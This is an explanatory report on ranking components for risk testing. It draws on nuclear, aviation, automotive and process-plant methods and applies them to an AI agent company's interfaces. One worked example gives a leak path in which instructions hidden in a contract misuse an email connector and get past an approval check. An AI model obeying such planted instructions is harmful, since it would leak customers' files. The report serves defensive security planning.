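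NEI applies this to the pumps that spray water onto the core of a boiling-water reactor when the pressure is low. The pumps pass the row for large pipe breaks because another automatic system with at least two trains can also supply water after such a break. They pass the other three rows because the reactor has several more ways to get water to the core. Other questions cover the containment building, such as whether the part helps to seal certain pipes that run through its wall. One "yes" makes the part significant.

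### Raising the unreliability of all low-ranked parts together

Importance measures can understate the risk of relaxing the rules for many parts at once, because each measure is calculated for one part, or one small group, while everything else stays the same. Suppose 100 parts each have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.004, just below the threshold, and each contributes to different accidents. Together they account for 40% of the risk. If all of them became three times as likely to fail, total risk would rise by 80%. The increase would be larger if some accidents required two of the parts to fail, because tripling both failure rates would make those accidents nine times as likely.

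The plant therefore multiplies the unreliability of all its low-ranked parts by the same factor, typically 3 to 5, and recalculates the total. It compares the increase with the NRC's limits, first for the system it has just ranked and then for all the systems ranked so far. If the increase is too large, the plant may have to lower the Fussell-Vesely threshold, for instance to 0.0025, and rank the parts again.

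NEI considers such a widespread decline extremely unlikely, since the plant would notice the extra failures and act long before it happened. This argument is reasonable for pumps and valves that fail often enough to produce useful records. But the plant is about to relax the requirements for all these parts at once, which is an obvious way for many of them to get worse together. Engineers should also choose a factor that monitoring could detect, because the study gives little protection if failure rates could triple without anyone noticing.

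### The expert panel

A panel of experts with knowledge of the plant makes the final decision. NEI recommends at least five members who together know plant operations, design engineering, systems engineering, safety analysis and risk assessment. They try to reach consensus, but a simple majority is enough.

The panel can raise a part from low to significant, but it generally can't do the reverse. A part ranks low only if the risk model, the defence-in-depth check and the panel all support that result. NEI is confident in the low ranks because a part has to satisfy several separate criteria, and that confidence would have little basis if the panel could overrule one of them. The panel members also have a conflict of interest, because they usually work for the plant, which saves money on parts that rank low.

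If the panel thinks the engineers evaluated a part wrongly, it can send the part back for a new evaluation. It also has discretion over how to rank parts that were flagged only by changing the model's assumptions, or only by a risk model for fires, earthquakes, other external hazards or shutdown periods. For these hazards, the panel sees the part's average importance, weighted by each hazard's share of total risk. Suppose losing a part would multiply fire risk by 21 but wouldn't affect any other risk. If fire makes up 1% of total risk, the part's overall risk achievement worth is only 1.2, and the panel may decide to rank it low.

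### Dependence on the risk model

The main objection is that the thresholds look precise, but the figures are only as accurate as the model. Even the software's settings can affect them. To save computing time, the software discards accident sequences below a chosen frequency, and some programs then calculate risk achievement worth from the remaining sequences. A part that appears mostly in discarded sequences would seem unimportant, even if its failure would make those sequences common. NEI recommends a cut-off 100,000 times lower than the total frequency, and further checks where a program relies on a saved list of sequences.

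Plants must review their rankings at least once every two refuelling outages and update the model where necessary. These reviews, along with peer review and calculations with changed assumptions, should catch many wrong numbers, but they are less likely to reveal an accident that neither the modellers nor the reviewers thought of. The defence-in-depth check helps more with such accidents because it covers what backup would remain without the part, though it still starts from a list of known events.

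### Parts missing from the model

No plant models every part separately. The model includes some parts only as pieces of a larger item or of an operator's action, so NEI wants people who know the model well to decide whether it covers a given part. The defence-in-depth check or the panel's review can still classify a part outside the model as significant. The panel asks, for example, whether emergency procedures rely on the part as the only way to do something, and whether its failure could start an accident that the modellers left out as too rare. It asks these questions about room cooling and instruments, which models often omit.

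The result for a missing part therefore depends heavily on the panel's knowledge. A part that isn't safety-related has even less protection, because the formal defence-in-depth check covers only safety-related parts.

Models also usually leave out common-cause failures that affect parts in different systems. NEI argues that these failures are negligible because design and working conditions differ between systems, and that in practice shared failures have occurred within a system. This argument is plausible for wear and maintenance mistakes, but much less so for software, because the same code may run in several systems.

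### The 2025 dispute over severe consequences

Pipes and tanks are difficult to rank by risk because they seldom break, so there is little evidence about how often they do. Plants adopting the rule had therefore ranked them only by the consequences of a break, regardless of how unlikely it was. A pipe was ranked significant if a break would have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing core damage. In *MTA PRA 001*, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research organisation, describes this approach as too cautious and expensive. In 2023 EPRI asked the NRC to approve an alternative that also accounted for how often pipes break.

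NRC staff objected in January 2025, and EPRI's *Submittal of Responses to the US NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2025) reproduces their questions. The staff wrote that the proposal could rank a pipe low even if a break would certainly damage the core, provided the pipe broke only about once in 100 million years. They had also found actual parts above the old 1-in-10,000 limit that the proposal would generally rank low because they contributed less than one core-damage accident per million years.

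An estimate of one break every 100 million years may not hold once a pipe is ranked low. Such estimates come largely from pipes that plants inspected and repaired under strict rules, and a low rank lifts many of those rules. The staff warned that plants could then make repairs with lower-quality materials whose failure probability nobody knows. If breaks became 100 times as frequent, so would the risk be 100 times as high, and the estimate that justified the low rank would no longer be valid. The probability that a break, once it happens, damages the core is safer to use because it hardly depends on how the plant maintains the pipe.

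EPRI replied that severe consequences are not the same as high risk, and that the NRC already accepts break frequencies in other decisions about pipes. EPRI's method also begins with ten fixed criteria that automatically classify many important pipes and tanks as significant. EPRI still withdrew the formulas that had let a low break frequency offset severe consequences. It also clarified that two of the fixed criteria include damage from flooding, and added a limit based on consequence alone. A part now ranks as significant if its failure would have more than a 1 in 100 chance of leading to core damage, or if its failures contribute more than one core-damage accident per million years. The equivalent limits for large early releases are ten times lower.

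The new consequence limit of 1 in 100 is still 100 times looser than the old limit of 1 in 10,000. In NRC's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2025), the staff acknowledge that this change, considered alone, makes the method less cautious. They note that a backup train has about a 1 in 100 chance of being unavailable. The new limit roughly corresponds to having one backup left after a break, while the old one would correspond to having two independent backups. The staff wouldn't accept the numerical limits on their own, but they accepted the looser limit because the ten fixed criteria had produced results much like those of the older method, leaving the numerical limits to catch unusual cases at particular plants.

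NRC staff also questioned whether tripling the failure rates of low-ranked pipes was a severe enough test. They had no technical basis for estimating how much more often pipes would break under a plant's own maintenance programme. Breaks are so rare that one or two could raise the rate for a type of pipe to more than three times its old value. The staff still accepted the factor of 3 for this method because they expected most plants to replace parts with the same kind of part. They also found that tripling flood risk would keep most plants within the NRC's limits, and they concluded that the method would be acceptable even without the tripling study. They did not approve the factor for ranking pipes in general.

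The formal dispute ended on 15 July 2025, when the NRC staff approved EPRI's revised method without conditions. The staff had drafted conditions a month earlier, but Lindeman (2025), in *Proposed Limitations and Conditions to be Contained in the Safety Evaluation*, asked on EPRI's behalf to edit its report instead, which is probably why the approval has none. NRC (2025) released its verification of the final report that September. The approval covers the older reactor designs whose operating history EPRI used. Owners of newer designs would have to show that the method suits their reactors.

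The technical disagreement is harder to settle. EPRI says plants generally prefer like-for-like replacements because they take less work, but the rule doesn't require them. Only experience with pipes under the relaxed rules can show whether break rates stay close to the old estimates, and that could take many years because pipes so rarely break.

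## How aircraft, cars and process plants rank their parts

A nuclear plant can calculate how much its total risk depends on one valve because it has a detailed model of how accidents happen. Aircraft software, cars and process plants use methods that need less modelling. All three consider how bad a failure would be, but they differ in what else they estimate and in what the result decides:

| | Aircraft software | Cars | Process plants |
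|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How often the dangerous situation arises | No | Yes | No |
| Whether people could still avoid the harm | No | Yes | No |
| How likely the part is to fail | No | No | Yes |
| What the result decides | Rigour of development | Rigour of development | Date of the next inspection |

### Aircraft software: the worst effect

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels, based on the worst effect that a failure of the software could have. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that engineers determine the level in a safety assessment of the whole system before they apply the standard. According to the engineering-software company Ansys, a companion standard, ARP4754B, also ranks systems and their components by their most severe failure.

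The table below combines counts from Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools, with examples from adacovex's *DO-178C DAL Levels*, the documentation for a tool that checks software against the standard.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prevents continued safe flight or landing | Flight controls | 71 | 33 |
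| B | Greatly reduces safety margins | Autopilot | 69 | 21 |
| C | Significantly increases the crew's workload | Flight management system | 62 | 8 |
| D | Slightly increases the crew's workload | Cabin pressure display | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | In-flight entertainment | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developers must achieve and prove, such as tracing every main requirement to the code that carries it out. Independence means someone other than the developer checks the work. From level A to level C, the number of objectives falls by only nine, but the number needing independence falls from 33 to 8. The top three levels therefore differ mainly in who must check the work. The big drop in objectives comes between C and D.

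The level doesn't depend on how likely the software is to fail. Rapita lists a failure rate beside each level, such as one in a billion for level A, but that rate is a target for the dangerous event. Meeting all 71 objectives doesn't show that the software achieves that rate.

Failure rates are a poor measure for software. Software doesn't wear out, so its failure rate depends on how often flights produce an input that triggers an existing fault, and no handbook on part wear can supply that figure. Testing would also take far too long to confirm a rate as low as one in a billion, as Butler and Finelli calculated.

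The second reason is weaker at the lower levels. Rapita gives a failure rate of one in 100,000 for level C. If that is also per flight hour, 100 copies running continuously would take about six weeks on average to produce a failure. Testers could therefore estimate the rate if their tests resembled real flights, though they can't do this for the most critical software.

Ranking by worst effect also makes sense against attackers, who don't strike at a predictable rate. But it doesn't help a company choose between two level A parts when it has time to test only one.

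The level also doesn't set a test interval. *AC 20-115D*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes DO-178C as guidance on planning, developing, verifying and controlling software and on getting it certified. It doesn't set a retest schedule for airlines, such as every year for level A software and every three years for level C. This is reasonable for software that stays the same and runs in the same conditions. For the example company, a level could determine how thoroughly to test each new version of the approval check, but not how soon to retest an unchanged version after attackers learn a new technique.

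### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, gives each hazard an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management (QM). Aviation's scale runs the other way, with A the strictest, and Jama Software warns that no official conversion exists between the two.

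Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, applied the standard to brakes for the US road safety agency. Analysts using it rate three things:

- **Severity**, from 0 (no injuries) to 3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure**, from 0 to 4, meaning how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
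- **Controllability**, from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the driver and others would find the harm difficult or impossible to avoid.

They then look up the ASIL in a table. When all three ratings are at least 1, the ASIL depends only on their sum. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

In one of the study's examples, a driver brakes hard at 40–100 km/h in heavy traffic, and a fault takes away control of the car's speed. The car could hit another vehicle and kill someone, so severity is 3. Exposure is 4 because drivers may spend more than 10% of their time in such situations. The driver could do little to prevent the crash, so controllability is 3. The ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D.

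In another example, the car turns unexpectedly while the driver swerves and brakes hard at 100–130 km/h. A crash could be just as deadly and as hard to avoid, but drivers rarely make such a manoeuvre, so exposure is only 2. The total of 8 gives ASIL B.

Becker and colleagues considered 201 driving situations and gave each of nine hazards the highest ASIL it received in any of them, so a hazard can't get a low level just because most situations are harmless.

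The ASIL in ISO 26262 does not account for how likely the part is to fail, which is easy to confuse with exposure. A brake computer expected to fail once a year would get the same level as one expected to fail once in a thousand years. The ratings also involve judgement. For unintended acceleration at high speed in heavy traffic, one analyst rated controllability 2 and another rated it 3. A one-point difference usually moves the result by one level.

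A low ASIL may also depend on another part working. Becker and colleagues assumed that the driver could still steer when the brakes made the car turn unexpectedly. They note that the same hazard may rank higher when the fault is in the steering. The assumption that the driver could still steer would be wrong if one fault or one attacker could affect both the brakes and the steering.

According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262 (2017)*, a hazard's ASIL applies to its safety goal and to the detailed requirements that follow from that goal, and it determines which methods the standard recommends. For handling software errors at ASIL C, the standard highly recommends only graceful degradation, which means giving up some functions to keep the essential ones. At ASIL D it also highly recommends an independent system running in parallel. As in aviation, the level sets the rigour of development but not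 when to test again.

### Splitting a requirement between two parts

Meeting ASIL D can be very expensive, or impossible for a complicated part. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes a way round this called *ASIL decomposition*, in which engineers give the same requirement to two parts with lower levels:

| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, or B and B |
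| C | B and A |
| B | A and A |

If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, each pair adds up to the original level. These numbers only put the levels in order, so the sum doesn't prove that two B parts are as safe as one D part. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) sets out the two conditions on which the pair's safety depends: each part must be able to meet the requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent.

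Suppose a car has two sensors to detect when the driver presses the brake pedal, and each misses one press in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss about one press in a million. If they share a power supply that fails once in 10,000 presses, both miss about one press in 10,000, which is 100 times as often, and better sensors would make almost no difference.

*Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* (2025) describes a similar problem inside a microcontroller. Two ASIL D signals may pass through the same multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs. A fault there can affect both signals, so the design may not achieve ASIL D. An engineer who checked only the wiring outside the chip would see two separate signals.

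Independence is harder to demonstrate for software. Two copies of a program have the same bugs, and Knight and Leveson found that even separately written versions often failed together. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) discusses decomposition for cars that use transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. It cites earlier work in which a car's systems checked the independence and diversity of redundant parts while running. Two models trained on much the same data could still make the same mistake, so a difference in design isn't enough to show independence.

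To protect against attackers, the two parts must also not share a way in. The example company's approval check and alarm don't meet this requirement, because an attacker can reach both through the administration console.

### Process plants: probability times consequence

Pipes and vessels in refineries corrode, thin and crack, so their owners need to know when to inspect them next. In *risk-based inspection*, owners set each item's inspection date by how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure would do. The American Petroleum Institute (API) publishes the principles as API 580 and the calculations as API 581.

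Topalis, Smialkowski and Cornic, in *3rd Edition of the API 581 RBI Standard*, give the formula for the probability of failure at time t:

probability(t) = generic failure frequency × management factor × damage factor(t)

The generic frequency is a starting figure for the type of equipment, and the management factor adjusts it for how well the plant manages safety. The damage factor grows as the metal deteriorates. Risk is the probability multiplied by the consequence. Kaley (2009), in *API RP 581 Risk-based Inspection Technology*, explains that the method treats the consequence as constant, so risk rises only when the probability rises.

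The plant then sets a risk limit and inspects the equipment before the risk reaches it. Cenosco's *RBI 581 Methodology*, a software handbook, notes that users choose the limit themselves under API 581. The software finds the next inspection date by increasing the equipment's age in steps until the calculated risk exceeds the limit.

Suppose the limit is $40,000 a year, and two parts each have a 0.005 probability of failing per year, which doubles every three years. One part's failure would cost $2 million and the other's would cost $200,000.

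| | $2 million part | $200,000 part |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | $10,000 a year | $1,000 a year |
| Failure probability at the limit | 0.02 a year | 0.2 a year |
| Doublings needed to reach it | 2 | 5.3 |
| Inspection due | In 6 years | In about 16 years |

In general, the time to inspection is 3 × log₂(limit ÷ current risk) years. A part whose failure costs a tenth as much can wait about ten years longer.

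If its failure probability rises smoothly, the cheaper part has about a 57% chance of failing at least once in the 16 years before anyone inspects it, while the expensive part has about a 6% chance in the six years before its inspection. That may be acceptable if a failure only costs money, but not if the $200,000 is an average that includes a small chance of killing someone. HSE's *Risk based inspection (RBI)*, guidance for British inspectors, urges care when plants average financial and safety effects.

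If a part's failure would cost less than $40,000, the part never reaches the limit, even if it is certain to fail every year, so using the formula would never result in an inspection. HSE, however, says a convincing case for never examining equipment will be "very rare indeed".

The dates are also sensitive to the estimates. If the probability started at 0.01, both inspections would be due three years sooner. If it doubled every two years, they would be due in 4 years and about 11 years.

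Some regulators therefore cap the interval. Topalis and colleagues describe a French gas plant that must inspect its equipment at least every six years, whatever the calculation allows. Under that cap, the cheaper part's interval would fall from 16 years to six, the same as the expensive part's. According to Inspenet's *Beyond compliance*, the American code for pressure vessels requires an internal inspection after ten years or half the remaining life, whichever comes first, unless there is a risk-based plan.

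API's *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2016) explains that an inspection reduces uncertainty about the damage to equipment. The inspection doesn't make the equipment safer by itself, but if inspectors find a wall thinner than expected, the plant can repair it or bring the next inspection forward.

The calculation covers only the kinds of damage the plant's team thought of. HSE calls identifying them the most critical part of the assessment, and reports that research found wide discrepancies between different plants' lists. HSE wants sample checks for damage the team has ruled out as well as for damage it expects. Checking for ruled-out damage matters because even an established model can be wrong. After a refinery accident, investigators concluded that the accepted limits for carbon steel exposed to hot hydrogen weren't cautious enough. According to Topalis and colleagues, API 581 then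 replaced its detailed model of this damage with a cautious screening method.

Kaley (2025), in *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology*, credits risk-based inspection with greatly reducing leaks over 30 years. She has long been involved in the method, so this isn't an independent assessment, and she acknowledges that unexpected leaks continue. She wants API to retire the current calculations and develop fully quantitative ones that use more data and AI. Better data should improve estimates for known kinds of damage, but it may not reveal a kind that nobody has listed.

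Of the three schemes, only risk-based inspection sets a date for the next inspection, because plants can measure how fast the wall of a pipe or vessel thins. The example company has no such measurement for its network filter, which an engineer could make useless in an afternoon by changing one rule.

### Minor parts that can disturb critical ones

Aviation and car-making share a rule that doesn't require any failure rates. *A part takes the rank of the most serious function it can disturb, unless its developers demonstrate that it is separated from that function.*

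A program that controls a car's cabin lights needs only ordinary quality management on its own, because nobody is likely to be hurt if the lights fail. But if it runs on the same computer as the brake program, which is ASIL D, a bug in the lights program could overwrite the wheel speeds that the brake program has stored in memory. A bug could also leave the lights program stuck in a loop, using the processor when the brake program needs it. This kind of sharing is common, since *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026) puts the number of connected software components on a modern control unit at tens to hundreds.

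According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), developers must build all the software on a control unit to the highest ASIL found there. The lights program would have to meet ASIL D. The exception is for programs in separate partitions with *freedom from interference*, which requires three protections:

- Hardware stops each partition from reading or writing another's memory.
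- A central watchdog makes sure that each task runs in the right order and for the right time.
- Checks on messages between control units reveal whether other software has interfered with them.

DO-178C has a similar exception, which it calls partitioning. With adequate separation, the lights program can keep its low rank, but the separation becomes critical because the brakes now depend on it. This is usually worthwhile if one simple mechanism can isolate dozens of minor programs. Testers can check the separation by making the lights program try to write to the brake program's memory and run in an endless loop, and seeing whether the brakes still respond on time.

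The braking study supports the rule. Becker and colleagues identified 722 possible causes of unsafe brake commands, and 162 of them, more than a fifth, were harmful interactions with other components in the car. They also describe a wheel-speed message with too low a priority on the car's shared network. Other traffic delays the message, so the antilock system keeps releasing brake pressure after the wheel has stopped slipping. The sensor and the brake computer both work, so testing each separately could miss the problem.

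Separation that works against accidents may fail against an attacker. For example, a checksum is a number that lets a receiver detect accidental changes to a message, but an attacker who can change the message can often calculate a new checksum to match. The developers would need to test the separation again with someone deliberately trying to get through it.

The example company's package service resembles the lights program. Two of the company's boundaries depend on it, even though its job of fetching software components sounds minor. The service should rank as high as those boundaries until the company shows that code in one sandbox can't use it to reach another customer or the internet.

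## How to rank the interfaces of an AI system

The example company has ten interfaces on its list and enough testers for only a few of them. It can borrow from each of the older industries. Nuclear plants calculate what would happen without a given part, aviation ranks software by its worst effect, and process plants bring an inspection forward as damage grows. Combined, these ideas give a procedure with five steps:

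1. List the interfaces, including those that only engineers use.
2. Name the harms to prevent, clearly enough that two people would agree on whether one had happened.
3. For each harm, trace every combination of failures that could cause it.
4. Ask what would happen if each interface failed completely.
5. Put interfaces of similar importance in order, according to who can reach them, how often they change and how old the latest test is.

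A harm needs a threshold, because "a security incident" could be anything from a leaked contract to a forgotten password. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes a method that Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed for power companies and other critical infrastructure. A company first sets a limit, such as $1 million in repair costs from an outage, and then lists events that would exceed it. The list should draw on past human errors, engineering failures and natural disasters as well as known cyberattacks, since an attacker may be able to cause the same damage on purpose. The company then removes any event that nobody could cause through computers.

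Engineers trace the paths backwards from the harm. They can use RAND's list of common failures to find links that a system diagram omits, such as internal tools that run any command the model generates without checking it, or credentials that several services share. If the same password controls both the sandbox and the network filter, an attacker who steals it can defeat both, so the two amount to one safeguard. Freeman and colleagues have their teams look for "unverified trust" at this stage, which is close to assuming an interface secure.

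An interface on the paths to several harms takes the highest rank it gets for any of them. Parts in nuclear plants and aircraft are ranked the same way.

### A worked ranking for one harm

Suppose the harm is that a customer's files reach another customer or an outsider. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that this can happen in only three ways in a given year:

- The sandbox fails to contain a program (probability 0.1) and the network filter fails to stop it sending files out (0.05).
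- The package service lets a program in the sandbox reach the internet or another customer (0.01).
- Someone misuses the email connector, for instance with instructions hidden in a contract (0.2), and the approval check fails to stop the message (0.02).

All five probabilities are invented. If the failures are independent, the paths have probabilities of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.004. They add up to about 0.019, or one leak every 53 years.

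The next step is to assume that each interface in turn fails completely and add up the path probabilities again. Without a working filter, for example, a leak by the first path requires only the sandbox to fail, so that path's probability rises from 0.005 to 0.1. The total rises from 0.019 to 0.114, or six times the current risk, and this ratio is the filter's risk achievement worth. The filter's Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of current risk that comes from paths in which it fails, or 0.005 out of 0.019.

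| Interface | Probability of failure | Risk of a leak if it fails completely | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package service | 0.01 | 1 | 53 | 53% |
| Approval check | 0.02 | 0.215 | 11 | 21% |
| Network filter | 0.05 | 0.114 | 6 | 26% |
| Sandbox | 0.1 | 0.064 | 3.4 | 26% |
| Email connector | 0.2 | 0.035 | 1.8 | 21% |

The order by risk achievement worth is the exact reverse of the order by probability of failure. A team that tested the most failure-prone interfaces first would start with the email connector, which people already misuse so often that constant misuse would less than double the risk. It would test the package service last, even though no other safeguard would catch a failure there.

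The sandbox and the filter have the same Fussell-Vesely importance because the first path needs both to fail. Their risk achievement worths differ because losing the filter leaves the company relying on the sandbox, which is the weaker of the two.

### What changes when the team assumes the package service secure

If the team never considers that the package service might fail, it will enter a probability of zero. The calculated total risk then drops from 0.019 to 0.009, although the system hasn't changed.

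| Interface | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|
| Package service | 111 | 0% |
| Approval check | 23 | 44% |
| Network filter | 12 | 56% |
| Sandbox | 6 | 56% |
| Email connector | 2.8 | 44% |

The package service has fallen from first place to last in Fussell-Vesely importance, but its risk achievement worth has doubled and is still the highest.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let p be the estimated probability that a part fails, b the risk that remains if it never fails, and a the amount by which the risk would grow if it were certain to fail. Current risk is then pa + b, and the two measures are:

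Fussell-Vesely importance = pa / (pa + b)

Risk achievement worth = (a + b) / (pa + b)

If p is zero, Fussell-Vesely importance is also zero, however large a is, so the measure reflects the team's own belief about the part. The numerator of risk achievement worth doesn't contain p, because the calculation replaces the team's estimate with certain failure. Underestimating p only makes the denominator smaller, which raises the result.

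If an interface has a very high risk achievement worth but a Fussell-Vesely importance of zero, the company should therefore check the assumption that it never fails. Only a test can help show whether that assumption is wrong, because a package service that really never failed would have the same risk achievement worth of 111.

Neither measure helps with a path that nobody traced. If the team had left the package service out of the paths, a would be zero and the risk achievement worth would be 1, the lowest possible figure. The administration console is missing from the paths now. An attacker with an engineer's password could use the console to open the network filter and switch off the approval check together, which would raise the risk of a leak to about 0.29, or 15 times the current figure. That is worse than losing either one alone, but the tables don't show it because each row changes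 only one interface. The company should add a path for the console and another for the document store, since a customer might get another customer's files directly from the store.

### Why the nuclear thresholds don't carry over

NEI's thresholds for nuclear plants are 0.005 for Fussell-Vesely importance and 2 for the risk achievement worth of a single part. The Fussell-Vesely threshold doesn't distinguish between the company's five interfaces, because all of them are above it and the lowest is more than 40 times above it. A reactor model spreads the risk over far more parts, so a part with half a percent of the total stands out.

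A worse problem is that the threshold of 2 can rank every interface of a system as unimportant because the system is already so insecure. A probability can't exceed 1, so no part's risk achievement worth can exceed 1 divided by the current risk. That maximum is 100,000 for a reactor with 10 core-damage accidents per million years, and 53 for the company. A company with a 50% chance of a leak each year would have a maximum of 2, so none of its interfaces could exceed the threshold.

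The same ratio also represents very different amounts of harm. Doubling the reactor's risk adds one accident every 100,000 years, while doubling the company's risk adds one leak every 53 years.

The company could set its own limit on the risk that remains when an interface fails completely. If the limit were a 1 in 10 chance of a leak in a year, the package service, the approval check and the filter would exceed it. This limit wouldn't become easier to meet as the rest of the system got worse. The risk estimates compared with it would still depend on invented probabilities, whereas the nuclear figures draw on thousands of reactor-years of records.

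### Zones and conduits in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of international security standards for industrial control systems, such as the computers that run a refinery. Part 3-2, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), requires engineers to divide everything in a system into zones and conduits and assess the risk of each one. A *zone* is a group of assets that share security requirements. A *conduit* is a group of communication channels that connect two or more zones and share their own security requirements.

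Engineers first identify the system's outer perimeter and its access points. They assess the initial risk, draw the zones and conduits, and compare that risk with what the owner will tolerate. Where the risk is too high, they assess it in detail. They set a target security level for each zone and conduit and write down their assumptions about the operating environment. The owner then has to approve the result, so a named person has accepted those assumptions.

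Some of the rules for drawing zones would help the example company. One is to separate devices that connect only temporarily from the rest. An engineer who followed it would have to ask what connects temporarily, and might then remember the debugging connection that somebody opened last spring.

Ranking a handful of zones takes less work than ranking every interface, but the result depends on where engineers draw the zone boundaries, and more than one choice can look reasonable. Suppose the company puts the package service in a zone with its other internal servers. The link from the sandbox is then a conduit between customers' programs and the company's own machines, and it needs an assessment. If an engineer instead puts the package service in the sandbox's zone, because the sandboxes are its main users, the link falls within one zone and could easily be overlooked.

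For the detailed assessment, teams list the ways an attacker could get in. *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2*, written by an engineer at the safety consultancy exida for the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, describes plants whose staff had to review more than 300 possible attack routes. The list overwhelmed the people who knew the plant best and did not make the analysis more complete. The article recommends starting with six broad categories from a public catalogue of attacks: social engineering, supply chain, communications, physical security, software and hardware. At the example company, the "supply chain" category should lead the team to the package service within minutes.

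### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also attaches extra requirements to certain interfaces. The Commission released it on 10 July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", for example because they could greatly help cyberattackers. The chapter covers models, not AI systems, so it probably wouldn't apply to the example company if the company built its agent on another firm's model.

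Only one kind of interface gets its own set of measures, the kind with access to *unreleased model parameters*. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers who sign the European Commission's Code commit to these measures for such interfaces:

- A security team carries out a "thorough review of any software interfaces with access to model parameters", or automated tools review the interface's code, or both. Automated review must be at least as strict as the strictest the developer uses for other sensitive code.
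- Only software and people that need access get it, with multi-factor authentication, and the developer checks this at least every six months.
- The interfaces have protections such as a limit on how fast data can come out, so that nobody can quietly copy the parameters.
- Few people have access that bypasses these protections.

Under the Code, the developer also commits to "regular independent external security reviews" and "frequent red-teaming" (simulated attacks), both "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". The red-teaming should test controls on network and physical access and find gaps. For "public-facing endpoints" (interfaces that anyone can reach), the Code adds bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report flaws.

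"As appropriate" lets the developer decide how often to run these tests and what they cover. The stated aim of the outside reviews is independent validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a developer with a strong security team could argue that it doesn't need them. The developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but it must justify the change in a report to the EU's AI Office. It must also name the kinds of attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders, which gives the office a standard for judging the measures.

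In effect, the Code ranks interfaces by one consequence, theft of the model. This makes sense for a developer, because nobody can recall stolen parameters. But the wording describes interfaces with access to parameters, and an attacker may reach the parameters indirectly. For example, a developer's package service may have no access to them but supply software to machines that do. Someone listing only interfaces with direct access could omit that service, although an engineer tracing paths to theft would rank it near the top. The frequent red-teaming might find such a route if its scope includes the package service.

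### Cox's objection to risk matrices

Many organisations would rank their interfaces with a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. An annex to IEC's standard has several examples, from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5.

The best-known critic of these grids is the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions. People tend to believe that a matrix reflects an underlying numerical ranking, but Cox proved that the two agree only under certain conditions. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof.

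They can disagree. For example, suppose the company counts a likelihood below 0.1 a year as low and one between 0.1 and 0.5 as medium, and counts a loss between $100,000 and $1 million as medium.

| | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface X | 0.09 (low) | $900,000 (medium) | $81,000 a year | Low |
| Interface Y | 0.11 (medium) | $110,000 (medium) | $12,100 a year | Medium |

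The matrix ranks Y above X, although X's expected loss is nearly seven times as large. A third interface with a likelihood of 0.49 and a loss of $990,000 would fall in the same cell as Y, but its expected loss would be 40 times as large as Y's.

Such reversals happen when the more damaging event is also the less likely one. For example, the company's package service is the least likely of the five interfaces to fail but would do the most damage if it did. Replacing the words with scores from 1 to 5 and multiplying them doesn't help, because the scores only put the bands in order, and an event scored 4 for likelihood needn't be twice as likely as one scored 2.

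*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people recommend risk matrices especially when they have little or no data, which is the company's situation. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to keep a workshop on track and start a discussion that may be more useful than the rating. That makes it reasonable to use a matrix in a workshop, but a low-risk rating is still a poor reason to leave X untested.

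### Cox's objection to multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

A common alternative is to calculate risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) reports that several methods for protecting US infrastructure from terrorists were based on this formula. The IEC's definition of risk combines the same three elements.

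Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, point out that the formula omits correlations between its terms, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose the company's network filter is open by mistake on 10% of days, and an attacker tries it on 10% of days. Multiplying gives a break-in on 1% of days. If the approval check is faulty on 20% of days and attackers also try it on 10%, the result is 2%, so the check looks twice as risky. But if the filter's attacker can tell when it is open and tries only on those days, the true figure for the filter is 10%, five times that of the check.

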